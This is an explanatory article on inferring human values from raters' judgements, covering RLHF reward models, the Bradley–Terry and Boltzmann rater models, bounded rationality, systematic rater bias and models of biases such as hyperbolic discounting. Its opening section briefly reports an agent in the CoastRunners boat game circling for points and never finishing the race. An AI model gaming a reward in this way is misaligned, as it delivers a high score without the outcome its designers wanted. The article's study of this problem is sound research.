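# Bounded rationality and human error in learning values from raters' judgements

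## Learning what people value from judgements that contain errors

Value learning means working out what an AI system should aim at from people's behaviour or judgements. The result is usually a reward, a number that represents how good an outcome or response is. Engineers can sometimes specify the reward themselves, as with a game that keeps score, but this is hard for most tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. It is hard to define a well-scrambled egg using the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well without giving people what they wanted. Even a game's own score can fail like this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe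 an agent that never finished the course in the boat-racing game CoastRunners because it collected more points by crashing round in circles.

People can supply a reward indirectly, through choices, scores or comparisons that give evidence of what they value. Raters are the people who provide this evidence. They have limited time, attention and knowledge, and some of their answers misreport what they value. The learner, which is the algorithm that infers the reward, therefore needs some account of how raters' answers differ from their values.

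### Demonstrations and comparisons

One kind of evidence is a demonstration, in which a person carries out a task. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain why the person acted that way, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Copying the person's actions would be simpler, but a copy can at best match the person. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward is more useful when a system must outperform people or work in surroundings that the demonstrator never encountered.

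Demonstrations require someone who can do the task, and nobody can demonstrate walking for a many-jointed robot with a nonhuman body. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people only to recognise good behaviour. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. They could also call the two equal or decline to compare them, and the researchers left declined pairs out of the data. Answers took three to five seconds on average. The researchers used between half an hour and five hours of this work per task to fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts the reward from human judgements, and trained an agent to score well on it. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

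Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as now one part of post-training, the work that turns a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant. When a program can check the answer, developers now reward correctness directly. RLHF covers much of what no program can check, such as style and preferences that are hard to quantify, where there is no answer key for correcting raters.

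### One comparison, from the screen to the reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked responses to prompts, such as a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. They ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Suppose that in one pair, a rater puts response B above response A, although A offers five short, distinct ideas and B is twice as long and, on a careful reading, makes the same suggestion three times.

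The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it puts out a single number for each prompt and response. Say it currently gives A 0.8 and B 0.3. Ouyang and colleagues treat the gap between two rewards as the log-odds that a rater will prefer one response to the other, which amounts to

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two numbers. Here the model gives a probability of only 0.38 to the answer that the rater actually gave. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, 0.97, and the training step reduces it by raising the number for B and lowering the number for A. If many similar comparisons bring the model to 1.0 for B and 0.0 for A, the probability becomes 0.73 and the loss 0.31. Only the gap counts: adding ten to every reward would change no prediction. In the last stage the reward model stands in for the raters,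 and the language model trains on its scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

When a rater ranks response B above response A, the reward model receives only that ranking. The model is adjusted by the same amount whether the rater weighed both responses and found B more useful or skimmed them and mistook length for substance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the learned function as a surrogate for the true reward and notes a tacit assumption that the two lead to the same best behaviour. Here, the true reward represents the rater's true preferences, meaning what the rater would judge better without the errors. What counts as an error is disputed. InstructGPT added a further difficulty because contractors judged on behalf of the users who had written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor's reading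 of a user's intention could differ from the intention itself.

### The reward and the planner

A rater's ranking of B above A depends on two unknowns, the reward and what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner. The planner is the function that turns a person's reward into behaviour, including every error the person makes. If R is the reward, p the planner and π the behaviour, then p(R) = π, and we can observe only π.

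For the career prompt, the answer fits a reward that favours A if the planner overrates length, and a reward that favours B if the planner is careful. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to single out the right pair of planner and reward. Learning R therefore requires an assumption about p, and every method makes one, even if nobody states it. The formula above is the Bradley–Terry model, the two-option case of the Boltzmann model. It assumes that the planner's errors are random and become rarer as the gap in reward widens.

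A model can predict what someone will do and still be wrong about what they value. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that assumes people do what they value infers that this person values smoking, and correctly predicts that they will smoke tomorrow. A second model, which assumes the person would rather be a non-smoker but gives in to craving, makes the same prediction, so observing more days of smoking can't distinguish the two. But a system acting on the first model would keep the person supplied with cigarettes, while one acting on the second would help them quit. Some economists would reply that the daily choice is the preference and the regret is just talk, and the smoking record alone can't show that they are wrong.

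Evans and colleagues also give a small numerical example, in which an imaginary person goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that allows only for random error infers that the person prefers doughnuts. Their own model, which also allows for giving in to a nearby temptation, puts the probability that the person prefers the café at 0.59. That hardly establishes what the person wanted, but the two models lead to opposite conclusions from the same three observations only because they make different assumptions about how the person plans.

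### Why people's choices fall short

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) is the classic account of where such errors come from. The "economic man" of textbook theory knows the options and their consequences, has stable and complete preferences, and can calculate which option ranks highest. Herbert Simon wanted to replace him with a chooser who has only the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. The term "bounded rationality" for this idea dates from 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Limited time now usually counts as one of the bounds, though the 1955 paper does not single it out.

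A chooser of this kind needs a procedure that takes less effort than finding the best option. Simon described one, now called satisficing. The chooser sets a level that is good enough, looks at the options one after another, and takes the first that reaches it. In Simon's example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable and may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next arrives. An offer of $16,000 then ends the search, although the seller would rather have had $25,000. With experience, the level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Satisficing can greatly reduce the effort of choosing. In two chess positions that Simon tried, looking for a good move instead of the best one cut the lines of play to examine from about 10²⁴ to fewer than 100.

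A rater ranking nine responses on a screen might read from the top and give first place to the first one that seems good enough, which may be quite sensible given the workload. But if the reward model treats first place as a sign of the best response, it will partly learn the order in which the responses appeared.

Simon's successors disagree about whether to call such shortcuts errors. Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases tradition, founded by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, compare people's answers with those of logic, probability theory or expected-utility theory and catalogue the systematic differences. In one of their problems, a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies a taxi as Blue in a city where 85% of taxis are Green and the rest are Blue. The typical respondent puts the chance that the taxi was Blue at 80%, but the intended answer is 41%. Gerd Gigerenzer and others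 in the ecological school study where simple rules work well, and argue that a biased rule can predict better than a fuller calculation when data are scarce. Critics of the heuristics-and-biases tradition also point out that some of the errors it reports depend on how the question is worded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment in which 77% of respondents committed a well-known fallacy when asked what was more probable, compared with 27% when asked what was more frequent. The third view is resource rationality, which *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) defines as the best use of finite time and limited computation. On this view, a bias may result from a strategy that is at least as good as any other the mind could carry out.

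The disagreement between the schools matters in practice for value learning, because the learner has to correct for raters' errors and each school would correct for different ones. Resource rationality in particular makes it easy to assume that a rater who used their time sensibly also gave the answer they would give on full consideration. A rater who skims because careful reading isn't worth the time has used their time sensibly, but the answer that goes into the data may still differ from the one they would give after reading everything.

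### Noise and systematic bias

Random errors, or noise, average out over many judgements, but systematic bias remains because it pushes each judgement in the same direction. Suppose that a correct but hesitant answer deserves 6 points out of 10 and a confident, less accurate one deserves 5. Each rater's score differs from the deserved score by a random amount, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. Now suppose every rater also adds 1.5 points for the confident tone, so that the weaker answer averages 6.5. The chance that the average scores rank the two answers correctly is as follows.

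| Ratings per answer | Noise only | Noise plus the 1.5-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 43% |
| 25 | 96% | 19% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 4% |

With noise alone, more ratings repair the ranking. With the bias present, they make the wrong ranking all but certain.

Agreement among raters, a common check on the quality of ratings, is sensitive mainly to noise. The contractors who produced the training data for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time, rates that Ouyang and colleagues consider quite high. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of their comparisons among four texts. These rates leave room for plenty of noise or for real differences of taste. They also can't rule out a bias that all the raters share, because a shared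 bias can raise agreement. Ouyang and colleagues also found that reward models trained on some of their contractors predicted the choices of other contractors nearly as well, with 69.6% accuracy against 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. This is good evidence that the models had captured more than individual quirks, but a bias toward confident prose would also carry over if both groups shared it.

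The same difficulty arises when researchers evaluate a finished system using the raters who helped to train it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls this "perilous". A good result shows that the system fits the ratings, but not whether the ratings capture what people care about. Careful design helps with some biases. In their final evaluations, the researchers showed the texts in random order, which turns a habit of favouring the first text into noise. Shuffling doesn't do this for a bias towards a confident tone, because the tone is part of the response and stays with it in any order.

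To correct for the tone, we would have to assume that raters favour it by some approximate amount, and that they do so by mistake rather than because they value it. The second is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a premise about values or errors that we cannot get from observing behaviour. The main question for the whole subject is therefore what we must assume about raters to infer their values from their answers.

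## Treating the rater's mistakes as random noise

The usual assumption about raters is that they tend to choose the better option and that their mistakes are random. The Boltzmann model turns this into a formula. If a rater chooses among options with rewards r_1, …, r_n, the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(βr_i) / (exp(βr_1) + … + exp(βr_n)).

With two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom by exp(βr_A) gives

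P(A over B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, with the rationality parameter β added. β determines how strongly choices follow reward. If A's reward is higher by 1, a rater picks A 52% of the time when β = 0.1, 73% when β = 1, and 99% when β = 5. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows the error rate approaches zero. A rater with a negative β would pick the worse option more often than not.

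The formula also implies that raters make more mistakes when the rewards are closer together. With β = 1, raters get a pair wrong 45% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.2, and 2% of the time when they differ by 4.

### Where the formula comes from

One derivation starts with a rater who doesn't always find the best option but does well enough on average. Suppose the average reward of the rater's choices is ε below the best available reward. Many probability distributions over the options would produce this average. Under the principle of maximum entropy, we choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what we know, because anything more specific would add information we don't have. We measure spread by the entropy, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the probability of choosing option i.

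We therefore maximise H under two conditions. The probabilities must sum to one, and the average reward, Σ p_i r_i, must equal the best reward minus ε. Using Lagrange multipliers, λ for the sum and β for the average reward, we set the derivative with respect to each p_i to zero:

−log p_i − 1 + βr_i + λ = 0, so p_i = exp(βr_i) × exp(λ − 1).

The last factor is the same for every option and only makes the probabilities sum to one, which leaves the Boltzmann formula. β is the number that produces the right average. For two options with rewards of 1 and 0, a shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.1 to β = 2.2. Random guessing would give a shortfall of 0.5, which corresponds to β = 0.

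The derivation links the formula only loosely to Simon's satisficing. Simon's house seller takes the first acceptable offer, so the outcome depends on the order in which offers arrive. The derivation assumes that the person does well enough but nothing about how they get there, so the order doesn't matter. It shows that the Boltzmann model is a sensible guess for someone who knows only how far raters fall short on average, but not that people choose this way.

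It also means that β depends on the task as well as the rater. A rater with a shortfall of 0.1 has a β of 2.2 when the options differ by 1 and a β of zero when they differ by 0.2. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), by contrast, treats β as a measure of the annotator's ability.

Psychologists reached much the same formula in other ways. Louis Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment treats comparisons as evidence of an internal, unknown utility scale (*Advances in Machine Learning for the Behavioral Sciences*, 2019). Random-utility theory develops this idea by assuming that each time a rater looks at an option, they perceive its reward plus a random error, and they pick whichever option seems best at that moment. If the difference between the errors on two options follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a normal bell curve with slightly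 heavier tails, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the case where the distribution has a scale of 1, which corresponds to β = 1. R. Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 by assuming that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) credits the Boltzmann model to Luce and to later work by Brian Ziebart and colleagues.

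### Only the product of β and the reward gap shows

Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time. The model fits equally well if β is 1 and the reward gap is 1, or if β is 0.5 and the gap is 2. Further comparisons can't show which pair is right, because the formula contains only the product of β and the gap. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) state the general rule that multiplying every reward by some number and dividing every β by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged. They set the scale by convention, adjusting the rewards to a standard spread after each round of fitting.

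RLHF developers usually fix β at a constant, often 1, and let the scale of the rewards adjust to fit the raters' choices. This doesn't affect the ranking of responses, since doubling every reward preserves their order. But the scale matters in the last stage of training, where doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty for drift. A wrong β also causes problems when rescaling the rewards can't compensate for it, either because something else has fixed their scale or because the same rewards have to explain the choices of raters who differ in reliability.

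### When the worse option keeps winning

In the career advice example, suppose response A, with its five distinct ideas, really is better by 1, but raters overrate length and prefer the repetitive response B in 70 of 100 comparisons. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model has to choose between "B is better by 1" and "A is better by 1", and starts by giving them equal probability.

Each win for B has probability σ(β) if B is better and σ(−β) if A is better. The ratio of these probabilities is e^β, so each win for B multiplies the odds that B is better by e^β, and each win for A divides them by e^β. If the odds start even, they are e^(40β) after 70 wins for B and 30 for A.

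| Assumed β | Odds in favour of the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1 | e^40, or about 2 × 10^17 to 1 |
| 0.1 | e^4, or about 55 to 1 |
| 0.01 | e^0.4, or about 1.5 to 1 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 |

Lowering β weakens the false conclusion but never reverses it, and more data cancels the weakening. With β at 0.1, a thousand comparisons that split in the same proportion bring the odds back to e^40. If the learner estimates the size of the gap instead of choosing between two fixed values, a lower β makes the error larger. A 70% win rate means that β times the gap is 0.85, so a learner that assumes β = 0.1 estimates that B is ahead by 8.5.

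A negative β would reverse the verdict on this pair, but it would also reverse the rater's other judgements, most of which may be sound. Someone who overrates length still prefers a correct answer to a wrong one of the same length. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use a language model to look for signs of bias and lower β only for the suspect comparisons. This makes a biased judgement count for less, but does not make it count in the opposite direction.

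A model can fit raters' choices well despite a bias like this. Suppose raters behave as if B's length added 1.85 to its reward. B then seems better than A by 0.85, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts the 70% win rate exactly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that standard training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the observed choice rates. When those rates follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, the trained model reproduces them perfectly, whether or not they reflect what raters value.

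### Getting β wrong, and fitting it

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how much the assumed β matters. They used a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, where the reward for a route depended on the colours it crossed. The learner had to infer the value of four colours from a simulated person's feedback, which was either five demonstrations, five comparisons between routes, or five emergency stops that halted an agent partway along its route. All the candidate rewards had the same overall size, so the learner couldn't make up for a wrong β by rescaling them.

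One version of the learner assumed that β was 1, and another knew the true value. A third estimated β in a calibration stage. The researchers assigned the simulated person four known rewards in turn, collected five answers for each, and chose the β that made the answers most probable. They then measured regret, which is 0 if the inferred reward leads to behaviour as good as the true reward would and 1 if the behaviour is no better than random.

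When the simulated people were much noisier than the default of β = 1 implied, using the default led to clearly higher regret, while the fitted β did about as well as the true one. When they were more reliable than the default implied, using it barely increased regret, although the estimated reward values were less accurate.

The asymmetry arises because a high assumed β makes mistakes very improbable. Suppose the person slips and picks the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 1. If the learner assumes β = 1, that choice has a probability of 27% under the true reward. At β = 10, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, and a single slip is nearly enough to rule out the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of such a choice falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never slips, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any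 assumed β, and a low value only slows learning. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern from separate grid experiments, with four levels of rationality and 30 repetitions. Slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality worked better than overestimating it, and with little data a deliberate underestimate worked best.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Some were short-sighted, some paid attention mainly to the most intense moments of a route, and some were too optimistic or too pessimistic about where their moves would take them. A fitted β reduced regret for the first two groups, but not for the optimists and pessimists. For people who were both short-sighted and focused on intense moments, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 when the learner had an exact model of the biases.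 The standard errors are around 0.1, so the improvement over the default is probably real, but the difference between 0.11 and 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

No choice of β helped in the career-advice example, because the bias outweighs the good judgements on the only pair that the learner sees. Fitting β probably helps in the grid because a short-sighted person goes wrong in some parts of it and right in others. A lower β keeps the learner from giving each wrong move too much weight, so the good moves can outweigh the bad ones. Fitting β also depends on the value carrying over from the calibration stage. For short-sighted people, the best β was much the same whatever reward they were pursuing, but for optimists and pessimists it changed from one reward to another. At some extreme levels of bias, all the candidate rewards fitted the behaviour about equally well, and the fitted β didn't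 help.

A study with seven real people had similar results. The researchers made demonstrations difficult by giving participants controls that slipped, and fitting β helped with these. It made little difference for comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of answer to request, because β also affects which questions are worth asking. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, because a demonstration is a choice from every possible move. Comparisons were more informative when people were erratic, because a well-chosen pair leaves out the many options that would reveal little.

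We can't learn much about raters of chatbot responses from seven people on a coloured grid. Calibration would also be harder with these raters. It is easy to tell someone that red tiles are worth more than blue ones, but harder to get a rater to judge career advice by values they don't hold, and they might make different mistakes when they tried. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that how to estimate β well in practice remains an open question.

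### A separate β for each rater

With several raters, a learner can estimate their relative reliability without a calibration stage. Suppose one rater prefers A to B 88% of the time and another does so 73% of the time. These rates correspond to log-odds of about 2 and 1. If the reward gap is the same for both raters, the first has twice the β of the second. The actual values of β remain unknown, since 2 and 1 with a reward gap of 1 fit as well as 1 and 0.5 with a gap of 2. *Relatively Rational* (2024) presents an algorithm that estimates these ratios together with the rewards.

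The method needs each option to have the same true reward for all raters. Otherwise, the second rater might be just as careful as the first but care half as much about the difference. Someone who likes short answers, in a group that likes detailed ones, would get a low or even negative β, and the algorithm would treat a minority taste as carelessness. A shared bias causes a similar problem. If most raters overrate length, the best-fitting rewards will favour long responses, and the few raters who judge them properly will look unreliable.

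Shejole and colleagues tested their own version of joint estimation on a task where everyone does share the right answer. About 4,000 crowdworkers had picked the older person in pairs of face photographs, making about 250,000 comparisons. The plain Bradley–Terry model put 79.01% of pairs in the right order, and adding a β for each worker raised this only to 79.21%. But the people who built the dataset had already removed workers who failed on easy pairs. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, who answered at random, always picked the same side or deliberately gave the wrong answer, the plain model's rankings became much worse. Rankings from models with a β for each worker worsened far less, even when spammers made up 44% of the workforce. Estimating each rater's β therefore protects well against people who aren't trying, at least where honest workers agree about what they are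 judging.

### Options that change each other's appeal

In the Boltzmann model, the odds of choosing A over B are exp(β(r_A − r_B)), which don't depend on any other option. Adding a third option may make raters choose A and B less often, but it can't change the odds between them. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

People often violate the Boltzmann model's prediction that adding an option will not increase the share of people who choose an existing one. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. Adding a decoy, the same London trip without the coffee, might make the original London trip more attractive, so that 40% now choose it. A learner that relies on the Boltzmann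 model would then wrongly conclude that the original trip's reward has gone up. Experiments have found effects of this kind in choices between gambles, in consumer choices and even in judgements of what people see.

A Bradley–Terry model may not fit even when raters see only two responses at a time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, use a hypothetical drinks market in which Pepsi and Coke each split the market evenly with 7-Up, but Pepsi beats Coke by 98% to 2%. In a Bradley–Terry model, an even split means equal rewards, so all three drinks would have the same reward, and Pepsi and Coke would split evenly too. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting model has Pepsi beating Coke 81% of the time instead of 98%, and beating 7-Up 67% of the time instead of 50%. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit gives more weight to pairs that appear more often,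 so the result also depends on which comparisons the researchers ask raters to make.

Larger sets of responses create more opportunities for such effects, and the InstructGPT contractors ranked up to nine at once. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) finds that reward learning that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives can encourage responses that conflict with people's preferences, and that the results are especially bad when each question contains four responses instead of two.

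*DeepHalo* drops the assumption. An option's utility becomes a base value plus adjustments for the other options on offer, which a neural network learns from data. An option gains utility when a decoy, a similar but worse option, is also on offer, and loses utility when a close substitute is. Two extreme options can together add to the utility of one in the middle. Zhang and colleagues compared this model with the standard Boltzmann form on records of real choices. For shopping trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, the typical probability assigned to the means of transport people chose was 18% under the Boltzmann form and 22% under DeepHalo. The figures were 39% and 45% for journeys to work, and 46% and 47% for hotel bookings. On the shopping data, a version that included only the effects of single options and pairs did practically as well as one that also included larger groups.

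Value learning needs more than better prediction. RLHF requires a reward for each response on its own, but *DeepHalo* gives an option a different utility in each set of alternatives. Zhang and colleagues point out that choice data don't determine the base value, which looks like the natural candidate for that reward, unless further constraints are added. De Peuter and colleagues keep a single stable utility for each option. In their model, people choose sensibly based on noisy impressions of each option's overall value and noisy comparisons of features such as price, and this produces the decoy effect. The stable utility can serve as the learner's target reward, provided that this explanation of people's choices is right.

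### Why the model remains in use

De Peuter and colleagues call models like Bradley–Terry practical but unrealistic. The model is practical because it gives each response one number, which the next stage of training needs, and because it is quick to fit. On the photographs of faces, the plain version took under a second to fit, while versions that added parameters for the workers took between 7 and 169 seconds.

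Treating mistakes as random noise also lets a learner handle contradictory answers. With a finite β, every answer has a nonzero probability under any reward, so later evidence can outweigh a mistake. If the learner instead assumed that raters never made mistakes, one wrong answer would rule out the true reward, and two raters who disagreed about a pair would rule out every reward.

Bradley–Terry's predictions are often close to those of more elaborate models. On four sets of human choices, the best model that De Peuter and colleagues built from their theory had a negative log-likelihood (a standard measure of how badly a model predicts) between 1% and 6% lower than Bradley–Terry's. The researchers who collected two of the sets had designed the options to bring out context effects, so the improvement on ordinary comparisons may well be smaller.

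The exact form of the noise often matters little, too. If raters compare two responses enough times, the learner will rank them correctly whenever the better one wins more than half of the comparisons, even if the errors don't follow a logistic curve and the assumed β is far too high or too low. When a bias makes the worse response win more than half, as with the career advice, the learner needs a model of the rater that includes the bias and its direction.

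## Writing known biases into the model of the rater

The simplest way to model a bias is to add a term for it. In the career-advice example, raters treat response B's length as worth an extra 1.85. A learner given this number can subtract it from B's apparent lead of 0.85 and correctly calculate that A is better by 1. But someone has to supply the number, because the comparisons determine only the sum of the true gap and the effect of length, and many pairs of numbers add up to 0.85.

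A fixed term suits a bias that has the same effect in every situation, but the effects of other biases depend on the situation. For example, someone may sincerely plan to start a diet tomorrow and then drop the plan the next day, and an optimist misjudges only choices with uncertain outcomes. To model biases like these, researchers write a program that makes decisions as a biased person would. They then use Bayes' rule to infer the reward, beliefs and biases that probably produced a person's decisions.

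### Inferring reward, beliefs and bias together

Evans and colleagues describe each possible person by five settings:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α).

Here p(s) is the person's beliefs about the world, such as how likely a shop is to be open, and U is the reward. Y is the person's way of planning, k is the strength of their impatience, and α controls noise in the same way as β. For any combination of settings, the program gives the probability of each action in each situation.

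After a series of actions a_0, …, a_T, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | a_0:T) ∝ P(a_0:T | θ) P(θ).

The learner runs the program with each combination of settings, calculates the probability of the observed actions, and multiplies this by P(θ), the probability it gave those settings before seeing the actions. It then rescales the results to sum to one. Evans and colleagues gave all values of a setting within fixed limits the same prior probability and checked every combination on a grid. To find the probability that someone prefers a café to a doughnut shop, the learner adds up the probabilities of all combinations in which the café has the higher reward, whatever their beliefs and biases.

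### Hyperbolic discounting and the doughnut shop

The impatience in this model is hyperbolic discounting. A person multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, delaying an immediate reward by one step halves its value, but extending a delay from 30 steps to 31 hardly changes it. Such a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When day 30 arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

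Suppose a person with k = 1 is walking towards a café and will pass a doughnut shop two steps before it. A doughnut gives a reward of 10 on arrival and −10 one step later. The café gives −10 on arrival and 20 one step later. Five steps from the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10/6 − 10/7 = 0.24 to this person and the café −10/8 + 20/9 = 0.97. These values change as the person walks.

| Steps to the doughnut shop | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
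|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 1.67 |

The person wants the café until they are one step from the doughnuts. Exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same factor for each step of delay, can't produce this reversal. Under it, each step forward raises both values in the same proportion, so whichever was higher at the start stays higher.

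The person's response to the coming temptation depends on whether they foresee it. Evans and colleagues call a planner naive who assumes that their future self will rank the options as they do now. A naive planner takes the shortest route, reaches the doughnut shop and goes in. A sophisticated planner predicts the change of mind and may choose a longer route that avoids the shop. If the detour puts the café nine steps away instead of seven, its value at the start falls only from 0.97 to 0.82, while the short route would end in a doughnut worth 0.24. In the program, the two planners differ only in the delay they use when imagining a future choice. The naive planner keeps counting the delay from the present, while the sophisticated planner resets it to zero, as it will be when the choice comes.

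Suppose a learner allows only for noise. For simplicity, each decision is a single Boltzmann choice with β = 1 between the two values in the table. At the door, the gap is 3.33 and the person buys the doughnut 97% of the time. From these choices alone, the learner would infer that doughnuts are better by 3.33, but without discounting, the doughnut's rewards add up to 0 and the café's to 10.

Purchases made at the door fit both explanations equally well, but decisions made at a distance reveal the bias. Suppose the person can also place a binding order from five steps away, where they choose the café 68% of the time, and the learner sees five café orders from there and five doughnut purchases at the door. The noise-only learner infers from the even split that the person likes both equally, and gives each decision a probability of one half. All ten decisions together then have a probability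 of about 0.001, compared with 0.12 under the program with the true rewards and k = 1. If the two explanations started out equally likely, the odds are now about 120 to 1 that the person prefers the café but is biased.

Even the right program doesn't determine which of the person's rankings is their preference. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted rewards, which favour the café, as the preference. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes someone who thinks a gym membership is worth buying but, once they have it, would rather go home than exercise. The paper points out that such a person no longer has an unambiguous "best" course of action, and that any discounting other than exponential can cause reversals like this. Saying that the person gives in to temptation is also an interpretation,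 because a perfectly patient person whose forecasts get noisier the further ahead they look can discount future rewards along the same curve.

### Three walks and the people who judged them

Evans and colleagues applied their method to short walks on a grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one walk, Alice takes the shortest route towards the café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, although the other branch was closer to where she started. Under the model, either her choices are very noisy or she is a naive planner. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them on the way. In the numerical example above, the café's later reward would have to be between about 13 and 33.

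In another walk, Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnuts. She may be a sophisticated planner. But if the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may instead have set out for noodles, wrongly thinking it was open. Her walk supports a high reward for noodles only in combination with that belief, because if she knew the shop was closed, the walk is no evidence of how much she likes noodles.

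Beth's detour also explains why the model earlier gave a probability of 0.59 that someone preferred the café, even though they ate doughnuts twice and went to the café only once. On the café visit, the person took the route that avoids the doughnuts. A noise-only model has to treat this visit as a slip. The 0.59 depends on the prior, and it rises if the prior makes very noisy behaviour less likely.

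The walkers are imaginary, so there is no true preference to check these conclusions against. Evans and colleagues instead compared the conclusions with the judgements of people who saw the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people who already had evidence that the walker liked the café gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. Their three most common kinds of explanation were also the model's three highest-ranked, and false beliefs and simple preferences came ahead of temptation in both rankings. In the third, 50 people judged the three-walk example, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café.

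With 50 people, 54% is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. It is still evidence against the rule that people value most what they choose most, because under that rule nearly everyone would have answered doughnuts. The experiments show that the model's explanations of behaviour are similar to people's. But people may misread one another, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

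### A catalogue of biases

Hyperbolic discounting is one bias among many. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, put a range of them into a common form by altering the Bellman equation, the standard description of perfect planning:

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

V(s) is the value of being in situation s. For each action a, a perfect planner considers every situation s′ that could follow and adds the immediate reward r to the value of s′, which the discount factor γ reduces slightly. The planner then averages these sums, weighted by the probabilities P, and takes the action with the highest average. Economists and machine-learning researchers separately came to use this equation to infer preferences from behaviour. Both usually assume that people solve it correctly apart from random shocks, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement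 Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that this leads both to the Boltzmann formula.

In the catalogue, each bias changes one part of the equation.

| Part changed | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Boltzmann noise | Picks better actions more often, but not always |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Misjudges how reliably actions have their usual effect |
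| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Overrates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Weighs losses and gains differently and responds less and less to larger amounts |
| Adding reward to future value | Focus on extremes | Cares about the best moment more than the total |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness | Discounts too steeply, discounts hyperbolically, or looks only a few steps ahead |

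Each bias has a number that sets its strength. For the illusion of control, the simulated person raises every probability to the power n and rescales the results to sum to one. If an action has an 80% chance of working, the person acts as if the chance were 94% when n = 2 and 53% when n = 0.1.

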